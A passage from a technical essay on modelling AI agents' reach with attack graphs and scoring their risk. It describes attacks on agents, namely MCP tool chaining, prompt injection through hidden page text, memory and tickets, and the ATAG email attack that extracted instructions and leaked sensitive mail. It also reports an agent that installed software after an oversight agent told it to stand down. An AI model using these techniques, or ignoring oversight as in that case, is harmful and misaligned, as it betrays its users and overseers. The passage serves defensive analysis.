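The search explores each node once and examines each edge once, so its running time is proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of edges. Heat-ray's organisation has 351,919 nodes and 4,516,176 edges, so a search takes about 4.9 million small steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. Following the edges backwards from a target, such as the payroll database, takes no longer and finds everyone who can reach it. Rating one agent takes a single search, but searching from every possible starting point in the same organisation would take up to about 1.7 trillion steps, which is why Heat-ray works with samples.

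### Steps that need several conditions

The search follows an edge as soon as it reaches the edge's starting point, but some steps need two things at once. For example, to copy the stored password data of an Active Directory domain, an attacker needs both the GetChanges and GetChangesAll permissions. If each permission were an edge to the domain, the graph would contain many false attack paths, but leaving both out would omit the real attack.

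When an attack step requires two permissions, BloodHound checks in advance which accounts have both and adds a single edge for the pair. SpecterOps' *BloodHound Glossary* calls this a composite edge. It works when one account has everything the step requires. It works less well when an attacker can meet the requirements by combining several accounts. For example, a company might require one account to request a payment and another to approve it. An intruder then needs both accounts to make a payment, and no edge from either account represents this.

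Logical rules can. The standard example is the system that Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) present in *MulVAL*. They write their rules in Datalog, a simple language for logical deduction, in which the payment rule might look like this:

```
canPay(P) :- controls(P, requester), controls(P, approver).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so P can make a payment if P controls both the account that requests payments and the account that approves them. MulVAL starts with the known facts, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Plain graph search is a special case with one rule: whoever controls a node also controls every node its edges point to.

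MulVAL's own rules are mainly about intrusions. Under one rule, an attacker can run programs on a machine if they can connect to a network service on it and that service has a flaw that allows a remote takeover. Other rules cover the ordinary behaviour of users and software. In one example, an attacker takes over a web server, uses it to get into a file server, and alters a program that the file server shares with office workstations. Eventually an innocent user runs the program, which gives the attacker control of the workstation too.

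Monotonicity keeps the calculation manageable, because no conclusion has to be withdrawn and the number of possible conclusions grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. On a 2005 desktop computer, the deduction took 3.85 seconds for an artificial network of 1,000 machines and 15.8 seconds for one of 2,000. Gathering the facts took longer, at about four minutes to scan a typical machine, but all the machines can run their scans at the same time.

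Ou and colleagues also ran MulVAL on a real network used by about 700 people. The scan found four known flaws on the workstations, but only one let an outsider reach users' files. The other three were useful only to people who already had accounts on the workstations. The administrators trusted those people, so they fixed only the first flaw and avoided restarting the machines to fix the rest. With only a list of flaws, they would have had no reason to treat the four differently.

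An administrator can also add a hypothetical flaw to the same system's facts and see what becomes reachable. With 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of software, testing each hypothetical flaw on its own took 12 seconds, and testing every pair took 273 seconds. A company could test a new permission for an agent in much the same way before granting it.

Monotonic rules, however, cannot express a condition such as "unless the approval has expired", so a permission that lasts for one hour or one use counts as permanent. This makes the calculated reach larger than the real one. Overestimating reach is safer than underestimating it, but a company that relies heavily on temporary access may find that doing so barely reduces its calculated reach.

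### Choosing what to cut

A search can produce far more paths than anyone could deal with. In the 2006 paper, Ou and colleagues explain that the number of separate paths through a graph can grow exponentially even when the graph stays small, and that an earlier version of their software failed when it tried to list them all for a real network of 20 machines. BloodHound's creators came to a similar conclusion from experience, and in the SpecterOps podcast *10-Year BloodHound Anniversary Pt. 2* (2026) they discuss why defenders can't simply list every path and fix it.

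Many paths share edges. Suppose a group of 200 accounts can administer one server, and an administrator who controls 500 other machines has signed in to that server. Each of the 200 accounts can then reach all 500 machines, which makes 100,000 pairs of account and machine. Unless there are other routes, all these paths depend on one edge, from the server to the administrator's account, and they disappear if the administrator stops signing in there. SpecterOps calls such an edge a choke point.

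Phillips and Swiler had already suggested looking for edges that many of the easiest attacks share, rather than studying the single easiest attack, because the probabilities would only be rough estimates. They also showed that finding the best set of defences for a given budget is hard in general, and so is finding a near-best set.

Heat-ray treats the choice as a problem called sparsest cut. It looks for a set of edges to remove that makes this ratio as small as possible:

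> total cost of the removed edges ÷ number of pairs of machines that the removal separates

No known algorithm can solve this exactly and quickly for every large graph, so Heat-ray approximates the solution. It picks up to 1,000 nodes at random, finds shortest paths to and from each, and counts how many of these paths cross each edge. Edges that many of these paths cross are good candidates for removal. This takes just under a minute.

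The cost in the formula matters because people need many of these edges for their work. An employee may need to be an administrator of her own laptop to update its software. Nobody could set costs for millions of edges by hand, so Heat-ray starts by giving them all the same cost and then learns from the administrator. In each round it makes 900 suggestions, the administrator accepts or rejects some of them, and a machine learning program uses the answers to estimate which other edges people would want to keep.

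Over ten rounds, Dunagan and colleagues accepted 1,745 of 9,000 suggestions. The changes were of three kinds. Groups with thousands of members had administrator rights on some machines, and Heat-ray recommended removing those rights. Powerful accounts were also signing in to many machines to run automated scripts, which left a ticket on each machine. The scripts could have done the same job without exposing those accounts. From the third round on, most suggestions were for administrators with powerful accounts to sign in only on their own computers.

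Before the changes, 981 of 1,000 sampled machines let an intruder reach more than 1,000 others. After the first round of only 78 changes, 453 still did, and after the tenth round 41 did, a reduction of 96%. The remaining 41 may be unavoidable, since administrators with important duties have to sign in somewhere.

The researchers calculated these numbers by deleting edges from the graph and did not measure them in a reconfigured network. They also decided themselves which suggestions were acceptable, using guidelines they had worked out with the organisation's administrators. For example, they assumed any account that signed in to more than ten machines was running a script. The 96% is therefore a forecast for one organisation, and it would be lower if some of the accepted changes stopped people from working.

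Heat-ray's comparison with simpler methods is good evidence that counting direct permissions is a poor substitute for following the paths. One simpler method multiplied the number of accounts in each group by the number of machines the group administered, then removed the rights of the groups with the highest scores. Another did something similar for accounts that signed in to many machines. Both used only a node's direct connections. Together they left more than 240 of the 1,000 sampled machines as dangerous starting points, while Heat-ray left 41. Looking for the largest groups was almost useless, because only 2.4% of the 3,000 largest had administrator rights anywhere.

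Agent A's path has two obvious edges to cut. The company could remove A's right to start the workflow, or it could restrict the workflow to harmless changes such as updates to phone numbers. If forty other accounts can start the same workflow, restricting it also protects the employee records from all of them.

### What no algorithm can decide

So far, the graph has stayed the same during the search, but some permissions let their holders change permissions. The owner of a file can share it, and a program may be able to create new accounts. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) whether anyone can predict where such changes will lead. Miller and Shapiro thought readers often misunderstood the paper's result.

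Their model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or a program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. A command first checks that certain cells contain certain rights, and then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a command might check that you own a file and then give somebody else the right to read it. A right can leak if some sequence of commands adds it to a cell that didn't contain it before.

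Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether a given right can leak. They used the table to simulate a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. They represented each square of the tape by a subject, recorded the square's symbol as a right the subject has over itself, and connected neighbouring squares by letting one subject own the next. Each command carries out one step of the machine, and creating a subject adds a square of tape. One particular right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

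The theorem still holds. In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li corrected two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper and proved that the problem remains undecidable under definitions of a leak closer to what people usually mean.

If no new subjects or objects can be created, the question is decidable, but answering it may still take far too long. Harrison and colleagues concluded that researchers would have to work on restricted cases.

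Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, studied one such case, a system now known as take-grant. It has four rules. If X has the "take" right over Y, X can acquire any right that Y has. If X has the "grant" right over Y, X can give Y any right that X has. X can also create new nodes and give up its own rights. Under these rules, the time needed to check whether a right can spread is proportional to the size of the graph, however many new nodes users might create.

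This is possible because the question reduces to an ordinary search for a path. If all the nodes are active users or programs, X can obtain a right exactly when a chain of take and grant edges connects X to someone who has it. The direction of the edges doesn't matter. For example, if X can take from Y but Y has no rights over X, Y can still obtain a right that X has, with X's help. Y creates a new node, X takes from Y the right to grant to that node, X grants the node the right in question, and Y takes that right from the node. The test assumes that everyone cooperates in this way, much as Miller and Shapiro's bound assumes that every program passes on any request.

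The take-grant model is too simple to describe most real systems exactly, but *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, concluded that with some extensions the model could be used to find security weaknesses in existing systems.

Attack-path tools avoid the undecidable problem in a similar way, by restricting the rules. Their developers decide in advance which ways of changing permissions to consider, and turn each into an ordinary edge. For example, BloodHound has an edge for the right to add members to a group. The search can follow it straight to the group without simulating all the ways the membership might change.

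The result is a bound on what an attacker could reach, given the chosen rules and the collected data. It can be too high because Heat-ray assumes that an intruder can take over every machine on which a captured account is an administrator, although a firewall may sometimes prevent this. It can also be too low because Heat-ray leaves out software flaws that would let an ordinary user of a machine become its administrator. If a tool finds no path from an account to the payroll database, one may still exist through a relationship that the tool doesn't model or a system that nobody scanned.

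Anyone who borrows the method for agents therefore has to choose the rules to suit the question. Heat-ray's login edges represent the theft of a ticket from a computer's memory, which arguably goes beyond permitted reach, so a rating of permitted reach might leave them out. The original BloodHound graph also had no node for an agent and no edge for the right to start a workflow, so it could not have shown A's path to the employee records until someone added both.

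## Mapping what an agent can reach

An analyst tracing paths through an agent needs to draw edges from the agent to whatever it can read, change or trigger, and edges to the agent from whoever can influence what it does. Both matter because an agent that can send payments is far more worrying if anyone on the internet can instruct it than if only three accountants can.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends keeping two graphs, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other showing where text came from and where it can flow. Some systems belong in both. A mailbox does, for example, because an agent needs permission to read it and may then follow instructions contained in the messages. A single graph can also work if the analyst labels each edge with its type.

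### Tools and credentials

A tool call is the simplest edge. It runs from the agent to the system behind the tool, and an analyst can find it in the agent's configuration. Read-only tools can matter too. Shi and colleagues point out that an agent with permission to read email could summarise meeting notes or extract password reset links. The agent may then be able to take over any account whose reset links arrive in that mailbox.

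Tools can also do things together that none of them can do alone. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets programs called MCP servers offer tools to agents. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but rejects dangerous ones. The second tool checks the command but not the contents of any file the command runs, so an agent can write a dangerous command to a file and then run the file. Neither tool's code calls the other, so ordinary code analysis finds no connection between them, even though an agent can connect them by using one after the other.

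Zha and colleagues built a program that looks for such edges. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, a language model judges whether the first tool's output or side effects could feed the second or meet a condition the second requires. A server with *n* tools has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, so 22 tools need 462 judgements, which cost about 19 cents. Ordinary code then searches for paths of up to three edges that start at a tool that accepts untrusted input and end at one that could do damage.

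In a sample of 100 servers, the program reported 20 such chains, and the researchers reproduced 19 of them in an isolated test environment. They also ran the last tool in each of the 19 chains by itself, and it never had the same effect. A reviewer who checked the tools one at a time would probably have missed all 19 chains.

A stored credential adds an edge from the agent to an account. How much of the account the agent can reach depends on where the credential is stored. If the harness stores a database key where the agent can't read it and lets the model call only one function, such as looking up an order, the agent can reach only what that function returns. But if the agent can run commands on the computer that stores the key, it can read the key and do anything the key allows. The analyst therefore has to find out what each credential opens and whether the agent can get it. This includes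 credentials that nobody meant the agent to use, such as passwords saved on its owner's laptop.

### Workflows and the confused deputy

Like a tool in Copilot Studio, a workflow can run under its maker's login, so whoever starts it acts with the maker's permissions. Two edges represent this on the graph, one from the agent to the workflow and one from the workflow to its maker's account.

Computer scientists call this kind of arrangement the confused deputy problem. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can execute, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to any file there, including the billing records. One customer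 chose the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

The operating system had allowed this because it checked the compiler's permissions, not the customer's. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and no way to specify which applied to which file. The code had been correct until somebody added the licence. Making the compiler check for the billing file's name wouldn't have solved the problem, because the directory contained other sensitive files and some people might have had good reasons to write there.

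Tymshare then added a way for programs to switch between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred a capability system, in which the customer would have to supply a reference to the output file and would have no reference to the billing file.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem for agents. Let R be the set of all pairs (*x*, *t*) in which *x* may access *t*. An agent is a confused deputy if it accesses a target *t* on behalf of a user when

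> (user, *t*) ∉ R but (agent, *t*) ∈ R.

In the paper's example, an employee who isn't allowed to open the HR database asks an agent for everybody's salary. The agent is allowed to open the database, and it answers the question.

An analyst can look for this problem on the graph before it happens. For each person who can instruct the agent, the analyst takes everything the agent can reach and subtracts everything the person could reach without it. The remainder is the extra access the person gets through the agent.

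*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies the term to an agent that somebody manipulates with planted text, and describes the situation as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." This is a different problem with a different remedy. If the agent uses only the permissions of the employee who is asking, it can no longer reveal salaries to employees who aren't allowed to see them, but planted text could still make it misuse that employee's permissions.

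### Other agents

Agents can pass tasks to one another, and this doesn't always extend their reach. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends narrowing permissions at each handover, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves what follows if every agent in a chain does so. In its model, each agent has a scope and a budget for potential damage. It can reach a resource only if the resource is in its scope and has a damage score that fits the remaining budget. Neither the scope nor the remaining budget can grow from one agent to the next, so by induction

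> reach(agent *i*) ⊆ reach(agent *i* − 1).

In such a system, an analyst who has mapped the first agent has already covered all the others.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that has its own account and permissions, because the agent that delegates to it may have much less access. AppOmni, which sells security products, found an example in ServiceNow, a widely used IT support platform. The platform grouped agents into teams by default, and AppOmni's researcher instructed a seemingly harmless agent to recruit more powerful ones for a malicious task. In The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025), AppOmni's Aaron Costello calls this "expected behavior" under certain default settings, not a bug in the AI.

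According to the AI Agent Index, an online catalogue of agents, ServiceNow has separate settings for who can use an agent and which data the agent can access. Someone who checked both settings for the harmless agent could still miss what it can reach through the agents it works with. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that such an attack works only if the receiving agent treats the request as approved. Models often do, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

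### Text and people

An agent can affect a system it has no connection to by writing something that the system later acts on. If a company automatically runs any code that arrives in a certain folder, an agent that can write to the folder can run code. The edge leads from the folder to whatever reads it, so the analyst has to look for whatever reads from each place the agent can write to.

An agent also connects the systems it reads to the systems it writes to, because it can copy text from one to the other. *MCPHunt* (2026) measured how often agents moved data between tools in violation of policy. The rates ranged from 11.5% to 41.3% across five models. Adding instructions to the prompt lowered the rate to as little as 0.3%, but the effect varied by model. An analyst shouldn't assume that a policy against moving data will keep it in place.

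People are harder to map. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that agents can influence what users do through nudges and recommendations. Whoever draws the map might also rely on people to stop an agent, for instance by counting a path as closed because the user has to approve the last step. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes how that can fail. An agent had recommended a tool to its user, who replied "continué", normally meaning "keep talking". The agent took this as approval and immediately began installing the tool, even though an oversight agent had told it to stand down.

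It probably makes more sense to draw an edge from an agent to the one decision its advice affects, and end the path there, than to draw edges to everyone who reads its answers. With edges to every reader, Agent A and every other popular assistant would reach everything that any employee can do, so the map would no longer help to tell them apart. The map would also exaggerate what agents can reach. A recruiter who trusts B's ranking gives B influence over who gets an interview, but not access to the recruiter's mailbox.

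### Who can influence the agent

An agent's settings usually show who can give it instructions. People who can edit the agent may have more power over it, because they can rewrite its instructions or add a tool while it keeps the same credentials. The map should therefore also include edges from these people to the agent, even if they never use it.

The largest group may be the people who can write something that the agent will read. Models cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions that someone else has planted in a document, an attack called prompt injection. Kim and colleagues list several places where an attacker could plant instructions, including web pages, documents, the agent's memory, and the names and descriptions of its tools. In February 2026, an attacker reportedly used prompt injection against an agent that sorted bug reports as a step towards getting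 credentials for publishing software, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*.

The agent's owner may never notice the planted text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) explains that on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, some text in a page's source is hidden when a person views the page. Most agents receive the source, so they read text that the person responsible for the project can't see. Attackers can also plant text in memory and configuration files. *Bad Memory* (2026) studies agents that trust these files as if the user had written them. But users often copy configuration files from strangers, along with any instructions they contain.

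### BloodHound's map of Microsoft's agents

In July 2026, SpecterOps added many of these edges to BloodHound Enterprise, the version of BloodHound it sells to companies. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes the extension. Shamir is a vice president at SpecterOps, and the post ends with an offer to book a demonstration. It gives no figures on how often the extension finds dangerous paths in real companies, but it describes the edges in specific terms, and Microsoft's documentation and outside tests support important parts of that description.

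The central addition is an edge called `AZAgent_ActsAs`, which runs from an agent to the account it uses. If an agent acts through its maker's account, the graph shows a path from everyone who can use the agent to everything that account can open.

Some agents don't ask users to sign in. If such an agent uses its maker's login, anyone with the link may be able to reach the maker's data. Shamir calls this an "anonymous-to-authenticated bridge". One team may have made the agent public while another approved the login, so perhaps nobody has considered the two decisions together.

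The extension also covers workflows in Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for automating office tasks. One workflow can start another, and each can use its own stored logins. After two or three steps, the permissions of the person who made the original request may not matter.

Another important edge comes from how Microsoft sets up agent accounts in Entra, its cloud directory. An organisation creates these accounts, which Microsoft calls agent identities, from a template called a blueprint. According to Microsoft, agent identities have no credentials of their own, and the blueprint uses its credentials to obtain access for them. Bertram (2026), in *Entra Agent IDs*, points out that one blueprint credential therefore works for every agent identity under that blueprint. On a graph, the blueprint has an edge to each of these identities, because whoever controls the blueprint can act as any of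 them.

Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) tested who can control a blueprint. The blueprint's owners and anyone with either of two administrator roles could do everything the tester tried, such as adding new credentials. The sponsors a company names for a blueprint had almost no technical control over it.

A blueprint can also come from another company. Anyone who has the blueprint's credential can then create agent identities in the customer's directory, and those identities can inherit the permissions the customer approved for the blueprint. The map of an agent may therefore need an edge that starts at the company that supplied the blueprint.

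Shamir's team leaves out edges that its software can't yet verify. It draws the "acts as" edge only after confirming that the agent doesn't use the login of the person who is asking. As of July 2026, the extension had no edges for:

- who shares a connection, which is a stored login to another service
- which accounts a connection gives access to
- who may run a workflow without being able to edit it
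- several relationships in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers who build agents.

Edges for Foundry's own agents, and for agents in Foundry that call one another, were still in development. Shamir defends these omissions by arguing that an attack graph is useful only if its edges have a clear and defensible meaning.

### Agent A's full graph

Agent A's graph includes most of these edges. The agent searches the wiki, creates tickets and starts the workflow for employee records. Suppose the workflow runs under the login of its maker, who works in IT support. The maker can write to the HR database and belongs to a group that can reset the password of the payroll administrator, who can send payments.

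Suppose the company has another agent that reads new tickets and runs scripts to fix common faults. It uses a service account, an account for software rather than a person. This account can read the customer database and change the company's code repository.

```
Agent A
├── wiki (searches)
├── ticket system (creates tickets)
│   └── script-running agent (reads the tickets)
│       └── service account (acts as)
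│           ├── customer database (can read)
│           └── code repository (can change)
└── workflow (can start)
    └── maker's account (acts as)
        ├── HR database (can write)
        └── IT support group (is a member)
            └── payroll administrator (can reset password)
                └── payments (can send)
```

A list of A's tools would show the three nodes that A reaches directly: the wiki, the ticket system and the workflow. A search that follows all the edges finds two more nodes at a distance of two edges, three at a distance of three, three at a distance of four, and one, payments, at a distance of five. A's total reach is therefore 3 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 12 nodes.

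None of these edges requires anyone to exploit a software flaw, so the whole graph counts as permitted reach. However, the graph shows the worst case, in which the workflow would do anything its maker could do and the script-running agent would follow any instruction in a ticket.

A accounts for only part of this access. If employees can also search the wiki and open tickets without A, they can already reach the wiki, the ticket system and the four nodes behind it. A adds the workflow and everything behind it, six nodes in total. For anyone worried about the code repository, the script-running agent is the first place to look.

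Agent B, which ranks job applicants, reaches two nodes: the folder of applications and the ranked list. It would reach more if the company set up a system that automatically rejected everyone outside the top five, because the list would then have an edge to that system. B can reach almost nothing now, but its inbound edges are more worrying because they carry text from the public, and any applicant can put hidden instructions in a CV.

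The company could reduce A's reach in several ways:

| Change | Nodes within reach | Includes payments? |
|---|---:|---|
| None | 12 | Yes |
| Give the workflow its own account, which can edit only contact details | 9 | No |
| Keep A's tickets away from the script-running agent | 8 | Yes |
| Run the workflow as the requesting user | 7 | No |
| Run the workflow as the requesting user and keep A's tickets away from the script-running agent | 3 | No |

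Running the workflow as the requesting user removes the edge to the maker's account. This cuts off five nodes (the maker's account, the HR database, the support group, the payroll administrator and payments) and leaves seven. An administrator might be able to do this with a single setting, because Microsoft's option to make agents use each person's own login also applies to Power Automate workflows.

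However, the change could stop A from doing its job. If ordinary employees can't write to the HR database, a workflow that runs as one of them can't update a phone number. Giving the workflow its own narrow account keeps the update working and payments out of reach, but leaves nine nodes reachable. Keeping tickets away from the script-running agent leaves only eight, but the path to payments stays open. The number of reachable nodes is therefore a poor guide to which change matters most.

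The count of seven also assumes that the user is an ordinary employee with no relevant access of their own. When the payroll administrator uses A, the workflow runs with the administrator's permissions, so A reaches nine nodes and payments are three edges away instead of five. Anyone who had planted instructions on a wiki page that A reads during that conversation could use those permissions too. Running the workflow under each user's own login prevents an ordinary employee from getting everybody's salary, but A's rating has to allow for the user with the most access.

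### Missing and speculative edges

A map can leave out edges that exist, which makes the rating too low, or include edges that don't, which makes it too high.

Some real edges are easy to miss because the agent's own directory entry doesn't show them. In Entra, an agent can inherit a permission if its blueprint allows the inheritance and an administrator has approved the permission for that blueprint in the company's directory. Compass Security found that these inherited permissions don't appear when an analyst lists the agent's details, so the analyst has to check both the blueprint's settings and the approvals. According to Microsoft's *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints*, a blueprint can also pass on everything that administrators approve for a given service, including permissions they approve later.

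An analyst also can't rely on Microsoft to keep the most dangerous permissions from agents. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent, and Microsoft's system blocked only 97. Some of the permissions it allowed had much the same effect as ones it blocked.

BloodHound's omissions could affect A's graph too. If the company had built A with Microsoft's tools, the extension could show that A starts the workflow and that the workflow uses a stored connection. The path might end there, because SpecterOps seems to leave out the edge from a connection to the accounts behind it. Shamir also lists no edge for text that one agent writes and another reads, so the path through the tickets would probably be missing. A might then appear to reach little more than its own tools.

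Speculative edges cause the opposite problem. They occur even in ordinary networks, and BloodHound has a setting to prevent false reports about who can sign in remotely to certain machines that run Citrix software, according to SpecterOps. They are more common where a language model guesses the edges. Zha and colleagues measured the effect by running their program with and without the filters that reject poorly supported guesses:

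| Version | Chains reported | Confirmed in tests | Share confirmed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With filters | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Without filters | 96 | 27 | 28% |

The filters removed 68 unconfirmed chains, but also eight real ones, which were 30% of the real chains the unfiltered version had found. Some of the unconfirmed chains may be real too, since a missing login or service can stop a test from working. Nobody knows how many real chains both versions missed. Both versions covered only tools on the same server, although an agent can combine tools from several.

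Leaving out doubtful edges is reasonable in a product that tells defenders what to fix, because every false path wastes their time. It is riskier in a rating, where a missing edge lowers the result without warning. A rating should probably keep the doubtful edges, mark them as unconfirmed, and give one result with them and one without.

For agent A, the two results would differ widely. An administrator can look up ten of the twelve edges in the configuration. The other two depend on behaviour, namely whether A can get the workflow to use all of its maker's permissions and whether the script-running agent follows instructions it reads in tickets. If the workflow can only change phone numbers and the other agent ignores instructions in tickets, A reaches four nodes, which are the three it connects to directly and the HR database. If neither condition holds, A reaches all twelve.

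An analyst can settle the question about the workflow by reading its steps. The script-running agent has no fixed steps, so the analyst can only test it, and a low failure rate doesn't remove the edge. If each malicious ticket independently had a 1% chance of working, someone who sent 300 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

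## Turning reach into a risk rating

The number of nodes an agent can reach is a poor measure of its risk, because a count gives the company wiki the same weight as the payroll. To turn a map into a reach rating, an analyst also has to judge how bad each action would be and how likely it is.

### What a count leaves out

A risk rating should assign severity to each action an agent can take on a node, rather than to the node as a whole. An agent that can read a customer database and one that can delete it reach the same node but could do very different harm.

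The rating depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. *SkillVetBench* (2026), which scores add-on packages for agents from 0 to 3 on several dimensions, gives deletions, sent messages, financial transactions and published posts its highest score for irreversibility. Some of these actions look harmless in a list of permissions. For example, many office agents can send email, which nobody can reliably take back.

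The scale of the possible damage also affects the rating. In *SkillVetBench*, a package scores 1 if the damage would stay within a team, and higher if it could spread to other organisations. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) instead counts the users or downstream systems that one successful attack would affect.

Speed multiplies the damage. As a rough guide,

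> damage = harm per action × actions per hour × hours until someone stops the agent.

An agent that wrongly makes one €200 payment an hour can lose €4,800 between daily checks of the accounts. If it makes 100 such payments an hour, it can lose €480,000.

Human approval can prevent some of this. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a list of yes-or-no questions about an agent's direct safeguards, recommends giving the user final approval over irreversible actions with serious consequences. Shi and colleagues propose a rule for when to ask for approval, which divides the system's trust in the agent's current information and plan by the destructiveness of the action. The agent goes ahead if the ratio is high, a person decides if it is in the middle, and the system blocks the action if it is low.

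Requiring approval makes a bad action less likely but no less severe. An analyst can treat approval as one more step on the path to harm. If the approver catches nine out of ten bad payments, the probability that a bad payment gets past that step is 0.1.

Likelihood also depends on who or what can reach the agent. The risk score in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) includes exposure, meaning how many users, documents, tools and outside channels can reach the system. The score also includes the knowledge, access and money an attacker would need.

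Shi and colleagues conclude from their halting-problem result that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance. That seems too strong, since a rough estimate can still be useful and a worst-case score doesn't require predicting the agent's behaviour.

### A worst-case score and an expected score

Let R be the set of actions within an agent's reach, and let *w*(*r*) be the severity of action *r* on a scale from 0 to 100. The worst-case score is the highest severity in the set:

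> worst case = max *w*(*r*), over all *r* in R

The expected score also uses *p*(*r*), the probability that an attempt to bring about *r* through the agent succeeds:

> expected score = Σ *w*(*r*) × *p*(*r*), over all *r* in R

To get *p*(*r*), the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the steps along the most likely path to *r*, as Phillips and Swiler did with their attack graphs. The analyst has to estimate separately how often anyone attempts that path.

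Agent A's path to payments has five steps. The probabilities here, like all the severities and probabilities in this example, are invented.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---:|
| A starts the workflow | 1 |
| The workflow does whatever its maker's account can do | 0.5 |
| The maker's account uses the support group's rights | 1 |
| The group resets the payroll administrator's password and nobody stops it | 0.5 |
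| The administrator's account sends a payment | 1 |

If sending payments has a severity of 100, A's worst-case score is 100. The path has a probability of 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, so payments contribute 100 × 0.25 = 25 to the expected score.

Suppose that changing the code repository has a severity of 80, reading the customer database 60 and rewriting HR records 50, and that everything else A can do is harmless. Each of these three actions has one uncertain step on its path, again at 0.5. They contribute 40, 30 and 25, which brings A's expected score to 120. The company can then compare possible changes:

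| Change | Nodes within reach | Worst case | Expected score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 12 | 100 | 120 |
| Give the workflow its own account, which can edit only contact details | 9 | 80 | 70 |
| Keep A's tickets away from the script-running agent | 8 | 100 | 50 |
| Both | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Which step should come first depends on the score used. The narrow account lowers the worst case, while keeping the tickets away from the agent lowers the expected score more.

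The worst-case score is easier to defend because it needs no probabilities. But it stays at 100 until the company has closed every path to payments, so making a path harder to use doesn't lower it. The expected score does fall in that case, but it treats a 1% chance of a disaster with severity 100 the same as a certain nuisance with severity 1. It also requires a severity of 100 to be twice as bad as 50, which is rarely true of scores from a questionnaire.

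A company can keep probability and severity separate by sorting risks into tiers. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) discuss this for advanced AI in general. In their illustration, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm might both be unacceptable. Where the estimates would be too uncertain, they recommend working through specific scenarios instead.

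### Where multiplying goes wrong

Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps assumes that the steps are independent. If both uncertain steps on A's payment path depend on whether the same administrator was careless, either both work or neither does, and the path has a probability of 0.5 rather than 0.25. If each step could work only when the other failed, the probability would be 0. A path with two steps at 0.5 could therefore contribute anything from 0 to 50.

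Dependence is likely when several agents on a path run on the same model, because a trick that works on one will probably work on the others. The attacker's own tools can also make the steps dependent. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), estimators judge how much a language model would help an attacker at each step, and they assume that a model's abilities generally correlate across domains. If so, a model that helps with one step will probably help with the next.

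Retrying makes a path more likely to succeed. A step that works half the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97). If both uncertain steps allow five such attempts, the path's probability rises to about 0.94, and payments contribute 94 instead of 25. An agent that retries failed tool calls could make these attempts without any attacker.

But retrying only helps if the outcome varies between attempts. The 0.5 for A's workflow reflects only what the analyst doesn't know about its fixed steps, so every attempt would end the same way. Recording which probabilities describe chance and which describe ignorance is useful, because more checking removes only the second kind.

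Attackers also learn as they go. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) describes a staged attack on an automated email responder made up of several agents. The attacker sent test emails, and only some got replies, which suggested a filter. Another email threatened the filtering agent with termination and told it to include its instructions in its output, and the system emailed those instructions back. The attacker used this knowledge to write an urgent-looking email asking for recent emails marked "Sensitive" or "Confidential", and the system replied with their senders, subjects and opening words. The last email's chance of success depended on what the earlier ones had revealed, so a success rate measured without that preparation would probably have been too low.

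Using only the most likely path can also make the score too low. If A had two independent routes to payments, each with a probability of 0.25, the chance that at least one worked would be about 0.44. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, rates each risk by its most plausible path alone. *MATRA* (2026) recommends looking at both the easiest path and the full set, since many paths of similar difficulty can create a serious risk even if none stands out.

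The inputs are also guesses, and multiplying guesses magnifies their errors. Using 0.3 instead of 0.5 for each uncertain step would make payments add 9 to the score, while using 0.7 would make them add 49. An expected score is probably good enough to rank the paths in one company, but not to predict how much harm an agent will do.

### ATAG's attack-graph scores

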